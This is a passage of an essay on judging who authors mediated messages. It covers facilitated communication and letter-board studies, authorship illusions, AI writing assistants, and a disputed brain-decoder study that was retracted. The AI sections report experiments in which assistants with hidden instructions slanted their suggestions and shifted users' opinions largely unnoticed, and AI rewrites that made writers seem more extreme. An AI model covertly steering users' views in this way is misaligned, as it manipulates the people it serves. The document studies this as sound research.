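Researchers could make style better evidence of authorship by rotating several users among several facilitators and checking whether the style changes with the user or with the facilitator. Even a style that changes with the user might come from the facilitators, because one facilitator might give each user a voice of their own, as novelists do with their characters, and a new facilitator who had read the earlier messages might continue it.

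### Tracking the eyes of letter-board users

Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020), in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, studied how people point rather than what they write. They recruited ten nonspeaking autistic people from a centre that taught the letter board, where staff considered them skilled users. One person's recordings were unusable. The other nine were 14 to 26 years old and had been learning the board for at least two and a quarter years. They wore glasses with two small cameras that recorded the scene in front of them and the movements of one eye.

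The same woman assisted all nine participants. She had taught the letter board for more than four years and had known each participant for at least two. She read out a short lesson, about either the corpse flower or the Polynesian discovery of Hawaii, and asked 24 questions. For each answer she held the board upright in front of the participant without touching them. Some questions were open. Asked about something they had had to wait for, one participant spelled, "Waiting for my dream girl." More than half of the questions had a single right answer, such as a word to spell, and the assistant knew those answers.

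Coders went through the videos frame by frame and marked which letter the participant touched and where he or she was looking. Participants spelled 83% of words correctly, and 94% of the letters they touched fitted the word they ended up spelling. Within correctly spelled words, the median gap between letters was 0.95 seconds. Every participant had at least one run of 22 or more correct letters. On average, participants looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, though individual rates ranged from 32% to 99%. They typically looked about half a second before touching. All nine looked at the correct letter first more often than in simulations that drew at random from their own glances.

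Participants were also slower to start a new word than to continue one, and faster with common letter pairs such as "nt" than with rarer ones such as "tn". Fluent typists without autism show similar patterns.

Jaswal and colleagues concluded that the participants had chosen the letters themselves. The right letter was the first or second item participants looked at about 60% of the time. If the assistant had been cueing them, she would have had to single out one of 26 letters about once a second, and the participant would have had to notice the signal, interpret it and act on it. The researchers expected this to be slow and error-prone, with the eyes passing over several wrong letters first. If the assistant had instead moved the board under a waiting finger, participants would have had little reason to look ahead.

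### Could the assistant have cued them?

The study does give good evidence that its participants pointed actively. By contrast, none of the Finnish children who failed message-passing tests kept their eyes steadily on the keyboard during facilitation, although the two who could type single words alone looked straight at it when they did so. Not looking is strong evidence that someone else is choosing the letters, but looking is weaker evidence of authorship, because a person following a cue to a letter would probably look at it too.

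Critics think the assistant's cues could have guided the eyes as well as the finger. In *Of Eye Movements and Autism*, Vyse reproduces a frame from one of the study's videos that shows the assistant holding the board in the air, where she could tilt or shift it without meaning to. *Critiques of Pro FC Articles*, on the website of FC's opponents, argues more generally, in response to a different study, that speed and accuracy cannot establish independent authorship when two people are typing together.

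Jaswal's argument from speed is weaker if the participants did not need a separate cue for every letter, and their faster responses to common letter pairs suggest that they had learned how English words tend to continue. Someone who has reached "sunfl" needs little help with the rest. The assistant might therefore have supplied the beginning of a word and the participant the end. The pause before each new word could then be time spent waiting for a cue, though it could equally be time spent planning the word. Cues from an assistant who spells fluently might also produce the same timing patterns as a participant who spells fluently.

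Nobody has shown that the assistant did this. The researchers could have tested it by playing the questions through headphones so that only the participant heard them, or by fixing the board to a stand. If participants had answered just as quickly and sensibly under both conditions, it would be very hard to argue that the assistant was the author.

In an earlier study, *Hidden communicative competence* (2012), Grayson, Emerson and colleagues tracked the eyes of one FC user who typed with physical support. He looked longer at letters he was about to type, and looked ahead to later letters in the word. The researchers considered this consistent with his being the author. But Saloviita and colleagues point out that he had failed message-passing tests and could not show that he could read or write independently. Either those tests failed to detect his authorship, or a person can look ahead in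 this way without being the author.

Jaswal's team chose not to use message passing. They argue that nonspeaking children lack the years of practice that talking children get at telling adults things the adults don't know, and that letter-board training uses material the assistant already knows. This lack of practice might explain why a beginner fails, but it is a less convincing explanation for the people in this study. If the answer about the dream girl was the participant's own, he had just told the assistant something she did not know, and someone who can do that should usually be able to name a picture she hasn't seen.

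The researchers also cited anxiety in unfamiliar experiments. Katharine Beals of Drexel University asked in The Transmitter why wearing eye-tracking headgear would not cause the same anxiety.

In Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs*, Jaswal accepts that an assistant could influence a speller, and recommends gradually reducing the assistant's involvement until she no longer holds the board. During the study, the assistant sometimes interrupted, or said a word aloud before the participant had finished spelling it. The researchers compare this to one speaker finishing another's sentence, but a speaker can say "no, that's not what I meant" without the other person's help.

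Advocates have treated the study as more conclusive than this evidence allows. Within a year, several organisations and two books had cited it as definitive, according to Beals's announcement of her published critique, *A recent eye-tracking study fails to reveal agency in assisted autistic communication*.

### Can letter-board users spell?

In *Literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, Jaswal, Lampi and Stockwell (2024) removed the assistant from the task by having 31 autistic teenagers and adults with little or no phrase speech play a game on an iPad that nobody held for them. The players tapped each letter or symbol as quickly as possible when it lit up. Before some rounds, the experimenter told them the letters would spell a sentence, such as "I should water the backyard today". In other rounds, meaningless symbols lit up in the same positions, or the letters or symbols lit up in reverse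 order.

A player who can spell the sentence can predict the next letter and reach it sooner. Players were tens of milliseconds faster on average in the sentence rounds, and 16 of the 31 showed this pattern individually. In those rounds the group also tapped common letter pairs faster and slowed down at the start of words.

In *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, Beals (2024) argues that years of pointing at letter boards could have taught players which letters follow which without teaching them what the words mean. Jaswal's team had considered this explanation but thought it unlikely, because common letter pairs gave no advantage in the reversed rounds and players were not consistently faster on common words.

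Beals replies that the reversed strings were obviously not English, so anyone used to English spelling would stop trying to predict them. She suggests scrambling the sentences into strings that look more like words. She also argues that speed should depend on how predictable the next letter is, not on how common the word is. Players were quick on "walking" and "outside", which are easy to complete after a few letters, and slow on "it" and "had".

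Her best suggestion is to add rounds in which the letters spell a sentence that nobody has read aloud. If players were just as fast in those rounds, they were probably relying on familiar letter patterns. If they sped up only after hearing the sentence, they were converting speech into spelling. That would be stronger evidence of literacy, but it would not show that they understood the sentence or could compose one.

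In *Jaswal et al. (2024)*, a question-and-answer page from the Jaswal Lab, Jaswal writes that the study was not meant to authenticate any method of communication. The study's results support authorship only indirectly, because a person who can spell could be writing the messages on a letter board, but could also complete a word more easily after an assistant cued the first few letters.

### What independent typing proves

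Beals asks why people who can tap letters on an iPad by themselves need someone to hold a letter board when they write. Jaswal answers that some nonspeaking people, including Jordyn Zimmerman and Hari Srinivasan, do communicate by typing independently, and that everyone in his literacy study was working towards it.

Jaswal and colleagues built on such cases in a January 2026 commentary arguing against more message-passing studies. In the abstract, reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, they note the long-standing objection that an assistant could influence the text during training, and argue that assisted typing deserves fresh study as a way of teaching. But finding out whether the teaching worked eventually requires asking the pupil to type an answer with no helper, which is very close to a message-passing test.

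Beals, Hemsley and colleagues (2026) objected to the commentary in *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication*, published in the same journal that May. Jaswal's team replied with *Independent typers exist*.

Researchers can check the claim in the paper's title. The keyboard should stand on a table or a fixed mount. Nobody should touch or prompt the typist, and nobody who knows the answer should be within sight or hearing. The questions should be new, so that the typist cannot rely on a practised phrase. A person who gives relevant answers under these conditions can spell and use language, and is the author of those answers.

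This also makes it more likely that the person wrote some earlier messages, especially recent ones, though it does not show which. An old message is more likely to be the person's own if it contains a private fact that the helper could not have known and that independent records confirm. If the typist's vocabulary shrank sharply on the day the helper stepped away, the older messages become more doubtful, although the change may also be due to typing alone being more tiring.

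One person's ability to type independently does not establish whether other letter-board users are conveying their own thoughts. Jaswal calls his eye-tracking results an "existence proof" that some people can do so with a board. According to Oman Observer, researchers now disagree less about whether such breakthroughs are possible than about whether they are as common as many proponents claim.

### Writing style after an AI rewrite

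Biklen treated peculiar writing as a sign that the user was the author, but an AI writing assistant can remove a person's peculiarities from a message she wrote herself. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) measured how much of a writer's recognisable style remains afterwards.

The researchers used personal blogs, emails from the energy company Enron, and Reuters news articles, all written before modern generative AI. They trained two kinds of program to recognise each writer from original texts: one that counts short sequences of letters and words, and LUAR, a neural network designed to recognise authors. They then instructed a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to rewrite messages excluded from the training data so that they were clear and professional. The loss is each program's accuracy on the original messages minus its accuracy on the rewritten versions.

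| Texts | Chance | Letter and word counts, before and after | LUAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, 50 writers | 2% | 81.0%, 42.5% | 81.5%, 15.0% |
| Enron emails, 20 writers | 5% | 93.8%, 65.1% | 71.3%, 18.8% |
| Reuters news, 25 writers | 4% | 91.0%, 81.0% | 71.0%, 70.0% |

The news articles seem to be an exception because each journalist covered one subject, so LUAR could still identify a journalist by topic after the style had changed. When Malik and Awan used only function words, such as "the" and "of", to identify the journalists, accuracy fell substantially for the news articles too.

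GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash reduced LUAR's accuracy on blogs and emails by similar amounts, between 52.5 and 60.5 percentage points. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants. A conventional grammar corrector reduced LUAR's accuracy by only 15 points, compared with 66.5 for the full rewrite. Asking the assistant to preserve the writer's voice improved results for the program that counted letters and words, but the rewriting still removed most of what LUAR had used to recognise people.

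In a test with 20 bloggers, programs could identify every writer from eight of that person's original messages, but accuracy on rewritten messages levelled off near 50% as more were added. That is still ten times the 5% expected by chance, so the rewriting left some distinctive features. The programs had learned only from original texts, and a program trained on rewritten ones might find habits that survive. The experiment did not test whether friends or colleagues would still recognise the writer.

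Malik and Awan found that the rewritten messages remained close in meaning to the originals by an automatic measure, even where the style was mostly gone. A failure to recognise the writer is therefore poor evidence that the assistant replaced her message. A familiar style is equally poor evidence that she meant what the text says if the assistant imitates her well, because the style would then appear whether or not she meant it.

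Suppose the tenant who might move out in June types, "hey, might be out in june, not sure yet!!" One assistant writes, "I am considering vacating the property in June but have not yet decided." This keeps her meaning but not her style. Another assistant imitates her style and writes, "hey, ill be out in june!!", which gives her landlord notice she didn't mean to give.

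## What writers and helpers report about who wrote the message

The tenant could catch this mistake by reading the letter before she sends it. If she reads and approves it, most people would call the letter hers, whoever chose the words. Facilitators likewise credit the speller with the message when they say they only steadied the speller's hand. The writer's approval and the helper's account can both be wrong, even though they come from people who were there and usually have no reason to lie. Helpers misjudge what their own hands have done, and writers approve sentences they did not mean.

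### Answering for a silent partner

Wilhelm von Osten kept denying that he had influenced Clever Hans even after he learned how he had done it. *Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) investigated how an honest helper can make this mistake. In one of its five experiments, 19 students each sat at a keyboard with one finger on a "yes" key and another on a "no" key. A partner, who claimed to be another participant but worked for the experimenters, rested two fingers on top of the student's. Both wore headphones. The experimenter told the partner to think of an answer to each question without pressing anything, and told the student to sense that answer from tiny muscle movements. But the partner heard only question numbers and the words "Answer please", not the questions themselves.

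The students got 87% of the easy questions right, such as whether a year has 15 months. They then marked on a line how much they and their partners had influenced the answers. On average they attributed 36% of the influence to the partner, who had actually had none. None of the 19 students put the partner's influence at zero, and six put it above half.

The 87% alone is unsurprising, because the experimenter had told students to guess if they felt nothing, and the best guess about another student's answer to an easy question is the correct one. The credit they gave the partner is harder to explain. That credit covered all 50 questions, though, and half of them were about the partner's own life, so some students may have felt sure of the easy answers and mistakenly credited the partner mainly with the personal ones.

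In the next experiment, 66 students first watched one of two edits of a television documentary about FC, one that made the method look widely accepted and one that debunked it. Students who saw the favourable version credited the partner with 41% of the influence, compared with 24% for the others, and were more likely to report feeling the partner's finger move or a pulse in it. The videos made no difference to how many easy questions they got right. Across the experiments, students who supplied more correct answers were no more or less likely to credit the partner, so a helper's confidence that the words are someone else's is a very poor guide to how many of them she supplied.

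The last experiment is relevant to letter-board helpers, who do not touch the speller, because some students only sat near the partner and tried to empathise. These students still credited the partner with 32% of the influence, compared with 43% among students whose fingers touched the partner's. The difference may be due to chance.

FC training tells helpers to add nothing of their own. Wegner and colleagues tested whether people can follow such an instruction by asking 64 students, working alone, to answer yes-or-no questions at random. The students got 82% of the easy ones right. Another group first spent five minutes discussing what randomness means and still got 64%. In another experiment, some students had a chance to win $50 for giving the most random answers. The prize did not make their answers more random, but those students believed they had got only 52% of all the questions right,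 when they had got 64%. Wanting to keep their knowledge out of their answers was clearly not enough for these students, though the results don't prove that nobody can do it.

### Movement without a sense of causing it

Ideomotor action is movement that a person causes by thinking about it, without being aware of causing it. Someone who holds a pendulum and imagines it swinging will often make it swing, and the pointer on a Ouija board moves similarly. Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues (1998), in *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, taught FC to 40 college students with a commercial training video. The students then facilitated for a confederate whom the researchers introduced as a disabled woman unable to speak. All 40 credited her with at least part of the messages, and most credited her with everything. In 89% of cases the messages matched information the students had received,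 most of which the confederate did not know. The effect was related to how readily a student moved a pendulum without meaning to.

These students gave the other person much more credit than Wegner's students did. One likely reason is that Wegner's students pressed two keys and never saw what they had produced, whereas a facilitator sees words appear that read like someone talking. Wegner and colleagues expected such feedback to strengthen the illusion.

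They doubt, however, that ideomotor action explains FC, because such movements tend to be small and seldom add up to a long message. They propose that facilitators choose letters by the same processes as in any deliberate action and then misjudge whose action it was. On this view, people infer that they are the author of an action, partly from who else could have done it, rather than sensing it directly. A facilitator who presumes that the speller is literate always has someone else who could have written the message. Under either explanation, a facilitator's sincere denial of having written the message is weak evidence.

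People also make the opposite error, feeling some control over someone else's actions. In *Vicarious Agency*, Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman describe an experiment in which participants looked in a mirror while a person hidden behind them reached forward, so that the person's hands appeared where their own should be. Participants felt more in control of the hands if they heard an instruction before each movement. A writer who has a thought just before an assistant completes her sentence might also feel more in control of the sentence, though the experiment didn't involve writing.

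### What former facilitators noticed

In 1992, Janyce Boynton was a facilitator in Maine when a 16-year-old girl she worked with appeared to type that her family had sexually abused her. Boynton had trained at a two-day workshop where she practised only on other attendees, The Daily Orange reports in *How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing* (2016). *Facilitated Communication Persists Despite Scientific Criticism* (2012) quotes her account of how she looked for signs of her own influence. She compared the messages with the girl's behaviour, looked for distinctive errors and turns of phrase, and kept her pressure on the arm to a minimum, but none of this alerted her to her influence.

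ScienceNordic's *Ouija board study highlights ineffective treatment for autism* describes a blinded test in which the testers took a girl away, let her hold a key and talked to her about keys. When she came back, she and her facilitator could not type what she had seen. When the testers held up the key in front of both of them, they typed the answer quickly. Boynton told The Daily Orange that facilitators are so busy talking, asking questions and watching the speller's eyes that they "lose sight" of what their hand is doing, and that the movements come to feel fluid with practice. She gave up facilitated communication and says that most facilitators are sincere.

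Rosemary Crossley, who invented FC in Australia in the 1970s, had the same worry at the start. She wrote that she did not know whether she was "subconsciously manipulating" her first student, according to BBC's *Tool promised to help non-verbal people*. Sara Chan, who facilitates for her son Tim, told the BBC that unconscious cueing was possible and that she didn't know whether it was happening. These answers are reasonable, since helpers can learn little more through introspection. Tim, who types that such criticisms are extremely damaging, has never taken a blinded test.

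Steven Li volunteered with an experienced speller after listening to a popular podcast about telepathy. In *Warnings From a Former Believer*, he describes holding a wireless keyboard in the air and shifting the right key towards the speller's finger. He thought this compensated for a movement disorder. Li was therefore aware of moving the keyboard, but not of choosing the words. By the third session, he had noticed that the speller made mistakes or stopped whenever he held the keyboard still or looked away. In the fourth session, the speller typed "finally a real friend", a greeting Li had received from another speller a month earlier.

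After watching a documentary about failed FC tests, Li concluded that he had written the messages himself, though he had not taken a test. His change of mind is another self-report and deserves the same caution as his earlier belief. The specific things he saw are better evidence, because another observer could check them by filming the keyboard or asking the helper to look away. Few former facilitators have spoken publicly, according to *Interviews with former facilitators*, so their accounts show how the mistake can happen but not how often.

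### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People who write with AI can usually communicate without it, so researchers can compare what they say with what the assistant did. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested continuations whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media in one group and criticise it in the other. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one, or keep typing.

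Judges then rated every sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Both assistants shifted answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

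Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The people who finished fastest moved furthest towards the assistant's position, so some of them probably accepted suggestions for convenience. But those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences also moved towards it.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second said it had inspired or changed their argument. Asking these writers whether the text was their own would therefore have missed most of the assistant's influence. The experiment shows that such shifts can happen, but not that they last, because the survey came only minutes after the writing and few people have entrenched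 views on the topic.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, but later experiments found the same kind of effect. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most participants did not notice its bias. Science Advances published the work in March 2026. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and people tend to hold firmer views about those than about social media. Digital Watch reports in *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* that warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and that biased suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments.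 Four of the five researchers behind the 2023 experiment also worked on these, so an independent team has yet to repeat the result.

It is still uncertain why suggestions should persuade better than arguments. Jakesch and colleagues point to self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their opinions partly from what they have just done, including what they have written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people writing with AI shift from searching their memory for ideas to judging and elaborating on the ideas in front of them, which might also contribute. A writer may reject several of those ideas and still never think of the one she would have had alone.

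### Whether a text feels like one's own

In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then reworded each account in the first person to make it more constructive, a technique therapists call cognitive reframing. On a five-point scale, participants' sense of owning the text fell by 1.93 points on average. They also rated the new version 1.29 points less true to their current selves, but 0.61 points closer to the person they wanted to be.

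We would expect ownership to drop if people simply noticed that somebody else had written the text, so the drop does not show whether the assistant got their meaning wrong. Some participants thought it had. One said it had misinterpreted parts of her account, and another objected to a sentence that committed her to embracing her identity, because she was not ready to say that. Others felt the rewritten thoughts were really coming from them. All of them had just read a version the assistant wrote, so feeling like the author was not a reliable sign of having written the text.

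Earlier work that Yang and colleagues review found that the more AI suggestions people included in an email, the less they felt they had written it, and that they felt no ownership of text AI had written entirely. Some people avoid this problem by asking AI what to say and then writing the message themselves. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 young adults who used AI this way, mostly for difficulties in close relationships. They cite earlier research in which users found such advice more authentic than AI-written messages. The words are then the user's own, but if she asked the AI whether to apologise and it persuaded her to, it may have contributed more to that decision than it would to an edited draft.

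### Approving a draft

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, gave writers an unusually good chance to catch an assistant's mistakes. They asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political propositions each. For each proposition, the writers first rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the finished paragraph, and the researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinions.

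Writers edited only 23% of these paragraphs, mostly very lightly. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said this was because it reflected their opinion better. Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On 100-point scales, these readers rated the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they read the AI versions, even though the researchers had left out every case in which the writer preferred their own paragraph. Most writers disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme.

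The writers may still have been right to approve. A shift of 4.5 points is small, and someone who writes hesitantly may come across as less committed than she is, in which case the AI version would be more accurate. But no one could tell from a writer's approval how readers would take the text. In a second study with 669 writers, the researchers warned some of them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but these writers neither edited more nor chose the AI version less often.

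Saving effort is only part of the explanation. Röttger's writers had already finished their own paragraphs, so choosing the AI's didn't save them any writing, though leaving it unedited saved them some revision. They may also have found the draft good enough, or not noticed the difference, since it is easy to agree with a confident sentence that takes your side of an issue. Participants in Yang's study went through their texts with an interviewer, highlighting, deleting and changing phrases, and found plenty to object to. Reading about their own lives probably helped them spot problems, and reading slowly may have helped too.

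A writer's approval is evidence that a draft says what she meant only to the extent that she would have refused a wrong one. Suppose she approves 95% of drafts that say what she meant and 70% of those that don't. If 80% of the assistant's drafts are faithful, her approval raises the chance that a draft is faithful from 80% to only 84%. A refusal would lower it to 40%. If a writer approves everything, her approval provides no evidence, however carefully she reads.

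### The speechwriter's employer

Many people will think this doesn't matter. Executives and politicians deliver speeches that other people wrote, and people still treat the words as the speaker's. If a competent adult reads a draft, could have changed it and chooses to send it, she has adopted it and is as responsible for it as for a letter she typed herself. Checking whether she had the thought first would be impractical and rather insulting. The draft may also be better than anything she could have written, which is why she asked for help.

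This argument is right about responsibility. The landlord is entitled to rely on a notice that the tenant read and signed, and an adult who lets an assistant change her mind is entitled to the new opinion. The argument is strongest when the principal knows the subject, has time to read, and can easily reject or rewrite the draft. A good speechwriter also starts by talking with the speaker about what she wants to say, and goes through several versions with her.

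Röttger's writers met most of these conditions, and their paragraphs still gave readers a different impression of them. When a writer adopts a message, it becomes her own, but that doesn't show that it conveys what she thought beforehand. This hardly matters for an ordinary work email, but it matters much more for a witness statement, or for a public consultation on a proposal, where the government wants to know what people believed before their assistants started writing.

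The argument is weaker when the draft is harder to check. Someone who approves 100 replies in a morning has not adopted each one the way an executive adopts a speech, and someone who cannot read the language of the draft has to trust the mediator entirely. Employers also usually know their speechwriter's politics, whereas most people in Jakesch's experiment thought the suggestions were balanced.

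The check fails altogether if the person's approval passes through the same mediator as the message. A person with a speech implant may be able to confirm a sentence with an eye movement that the decoder does not interpret, but a speller who communicates only through a facilitator has no independent way to confirm one.

### Making approval informative

The simplest improvement is to have the principal write down her point before she sees a draft. The tenant could note "June possible, not decided", and she or someone else could then compare the letter with the note. Röttger's writers left such a record in their ratings and reasons. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked participants after the task to recall their earlier opinions, and found that the assistant had shifted even those recollections,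 by 14% of a standard deviation. Writing a note in advance may make the writer slightly more committed to her view, but a later recollection may already reflect the assistant's opinion.

A tester could measure whether the writer reads drafts carefully, which a note cannot show, by mixing altered drafts with faithful ones and counting how many of each she approves. The altered drafts could change "might" to "will" or drop a condition. Nobody should send them, and the writer should agree to the test in advance without knowing which drafts are altered. The faithful drafts are necessary because someone who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

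If the writer in the earlier example approved only 10% of altered drafts instead of 70%, her approval would raise the chance that a draft is faithful from 80% to about 97%. Measuring her error rate takes many drafts, though. If she wrongly approved two of 20 altered drafts, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. She would have to reject 59 altered drafts in a row to show with 95% confidence that she wrongly approves fewer than one in 20. A company could pool results across many employees, but this would hide an employee who approves drafts without reading them.

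The alterations also have to resemble the mistakes the assistant actually makes. A writer who catches every wrong date may still miss a slightly overconfident tone, and she will probably read more carefully when she knows she is being tested. The test would not detect shaping even if she scored perfectly, so she still needs the earlier note.

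## Testing brain decoders with noise and shuffled labels

A completely paralysed person has no separate way to confirm what a brain decoder writes for her, but researchers can test a decoder in ways they cannot test a human facilitator. They can rerun it on the same recordings, give it random numbers instead of brain activity, or pair the recordings with the wrong answers and see whether the results still look good.

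### How a decoder learns

To build a yes-or-no decoder, researchers record a person's brain activity while she silently answers questions whose answers they already know. They reduce each recording to a few numbers, such as the average blood oxygen at several points on the head, and label it "yes" or "no". A program called a classifier then looks for a rule that separates the two sets of numbers. Finally, the researchers apply the rule to recordings they left out of training and count how often it is right. Scherer (2019), in *Thought-based interaction*, stresses this last step because a flexible rule can fit quirks in the training recordings and then fail on new ones.

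Even on new recordings, a decoder can score well without using any information from the brain. In Scherer's example, 60 of 80 questions have the same answer, so a decoder that always gives that answer scores 75%. A decoder can also score well by luck if the test is short. Flipping a coin to answer 20 yes-or-no questions gives at least 14 right answers about once in 17 attempts.

A text decoder, which usually includes a language model, can also score well by learning what kind of text to expect. Training adjusts the whole system to reduce errors, and if the recordings are noisy, learning the style and subject matter of the training sentences may reduce errors far more than decoding the recordings. The decoder may then produce sentences typical of the dataset, whatever the person was thinking.

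A null-input control replaces the recordings with noise to measure how well the decoder performs without them. A permutation test keeps the recordings but shuffles their labels, so a recording of "yes" may carry the label "no". Shuffling breaks any real link between recordings and labels, so a valid analysis should then find one only occasionally, by chance.

### Yes or no from blood flow

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually paralyses the body. Some people who accept artificial ventilation eventually lose even their eye movements, a condition called the completely locked-in state. *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) reported that four people with ALS could answer questions through changes in blood flow. Two were already completely locked in and two were entering that state.

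The researchers shone near-infrared light through each patient's skull to measure blood oxygen over the front and centre of the brain. In each session, patients heard ten true statements and ten false ones, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", and thought "ja" or "nein". After several days of training, patients began to receive feedback on their decoded answers, and three of them also heard open questions, including some about their quality of life. The researchers reported that more than 70% of answers were correct. Those three patients repeatedly answered "yes" to the questions about quality of life. The researchers took this as a sign of a positive attitude to life, and the families kept using the system.

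The paper's tables show that its accuracies for the feedback and open-question sessions, between 76% and 79% for three patients, are averages over only the sessions that reached a chance threshold of 70%. This selection inflated the figures, since even random guessing would average 72% over the 20-question sessions in which it scored at least 70%. But the selection cannot explain the whole result, because guessing seldom scores that high and the decoder reportedly did so on ten of the 14 days with feedback or open-question sessions.

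The eye recordings are harder to explain. The patients could not communicate with their eyes, and the researchers found no significant difference in eye signals between true and false statements. But a classifier using only eye signals beat the chance threshold on 25 of 49 training days, compared with 19 for one using electrical activity from the scalp and 39 for the blood-flow classifier. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three such days. Either the patients were still moving their eyes very slightly when they answered, or the scoring was too lenient, which would have inflated the blood-flow results as well.

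### The averaging error and the shuffled answers

Martin Spüler, then at the University of Tübingen, reanalysed the data that Chaudhary's team had published. In *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019), he mainly criticises the order in which the team averaged the measurements.

The equipment took measurements at 20 places on the head, called channels. For each channel, the team averaged the "yes" recordings over all trials and sessions, and did the same for the "no" recordings. They then ran a t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter in the data. After this averaging, the only scatter left was between channels, so the test could not account for how much the patient's responses varied from one question or day to the next.

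Suppose someone hangs 20 thermometers in one garden to find out whether Mondays are warmer than Tuesdays. All 20 read half a degree higher on Monday than on Tuesday, but the readings cover only one Monday and one Tuesday. Channels on the same head are like these thermometers, because a change in blood pressure or a slow drift in the equipment affects many of them at once.

For n measurements that all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the equivalent number of independent measurements is

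n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Twenty channels with a correlation of 0.9 amount to about 1.1 independent measurements. A test that treats them as 20 independent measurements will therefore make small accidental differences look highly significant.

Spüler confirmed the problem with a permutation test. He shuffled the trials at random, so that the "yes" and "no" groups were unrelated to the questions, and repeated the team's analysis. It found a significant difference in all ten shuffles, whereas a sound test at the 5% level would find one in about one shuffle in 20. When Spüler averaged over the channels first and kept the variation between sessions, the difference between real "yes" and "no" answers was not significant for any patient.

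The permutation test discredited the team's statistics but didn't show that the patients' answers were absent from the data, so Spüler also trained a classifier of the same general type on each day's recordings and tested it on held-out recordings from the same day. It was right 49.4% of the time on average, and above chance on none of the 42 days. Chaudhary's team had asked roughly 65 training questions a day, enough for a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% to beat chance on most days.

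Spüler could not repeat the original classification exactly, because the paper left out some of the settings. He could not explain the accuracies above 70% that the team reported during live sessions. Scherer thought the choice of one classifier setting was probably a main reason the two sides got different results. If so, the researchers needed to choose that setting without looking at the test answers, because trying several settings and keeping the best is another way chance can inflate accuracy.

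### The authors' reply

In their response to Spüler's commentary, Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer rejected both of his conclusions. They pointed out that they had plotted each channel separately because different channels measure different parts of the brain. They also said a new analysis confirmed the difference between "yes" and "no". But plotting the channels separately does not answer Spüler's objection that the t-test had treated them as independent. The main text of the reply also does not explain why shuffled answers had produced significant results.

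Their argument about sleep is better. Completely locked-in patients doze for much of the day, and a decoder trained on recordings of a sleeping person will learn nothing useful. They argued that mixing sessions at random had probably spoiled Spüler's results, but he had trained a separate classifier for each day, so any mixing was within a day. Researchers could reasonably exclude drowsy periods if they identified them from brain waves before looking at the decoder's accuracy. But excluding sessions because the decoder did badly would make almost any method look successful.

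Spüler also suggested that these patients' slowed brain waves might indicate impaired cognition, which would explain why decoders kept failing. The authors called this inference medically dangerous and said that breathing through a tube in the windpipe could by itself slow the waves. A decoder's failure does not show whether a patient can think clearly, because it would also fail for an alert patient whose thoughts the equipment could not detect.

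### Misconduct findings, retractions and a settlement

Spüler had also raised allegations of misconduct in April 2018. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, announced its decision in *Scientific Misconduct* (2019). Its committee found that Chaudhary and the senior author, Niels Birbaumer, had not filmed all of the patients' examinations, although the 2017 paper said they had. They had also analysed individual patients' data only in summary form and left out a good deal of data without making this clear, the committee found. It found another misrepresentation in the data connected with the 2019 reply. The DFG barred Birbaumer for five years, and Chaudhary for three, from applying for its grants and reviewing for it.

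The University of Tübingen also found misconduct. According to Discover Magazine's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*, its investigators cited selective use of data, missing data, undisclosed scripts, and possible data corruption from incorrect analysis.

The editors of PLOS Biology retracted both publications in December 2019. Their notices, *Retraction* (2019) for the original paper and *Retraction* (2019) for the reply, cite the misconduct findings. The authors stood by their data and conclusions and declined to sign the notices.

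Birbaumer sued the DFG in 2020, and they settled in 2022. Under the terms in DFG (2022), the sanctions against him ended on 1 January 2023, well before their five-year term was due to end. Both sides agreed that the DFG had followed its procedures properly, but the court made no final finding on the allegations, and each side kept its own view of them. Birbaumer had publicly said he had won, which the DFG disputed.

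The evidence against the 2017 result is Spüler's reanalysis, which would be just as strong without any misconduct. The DFG did not rule on whether blood flow can reveal a patient's answers, and the retraction notices do not establish whether it can.

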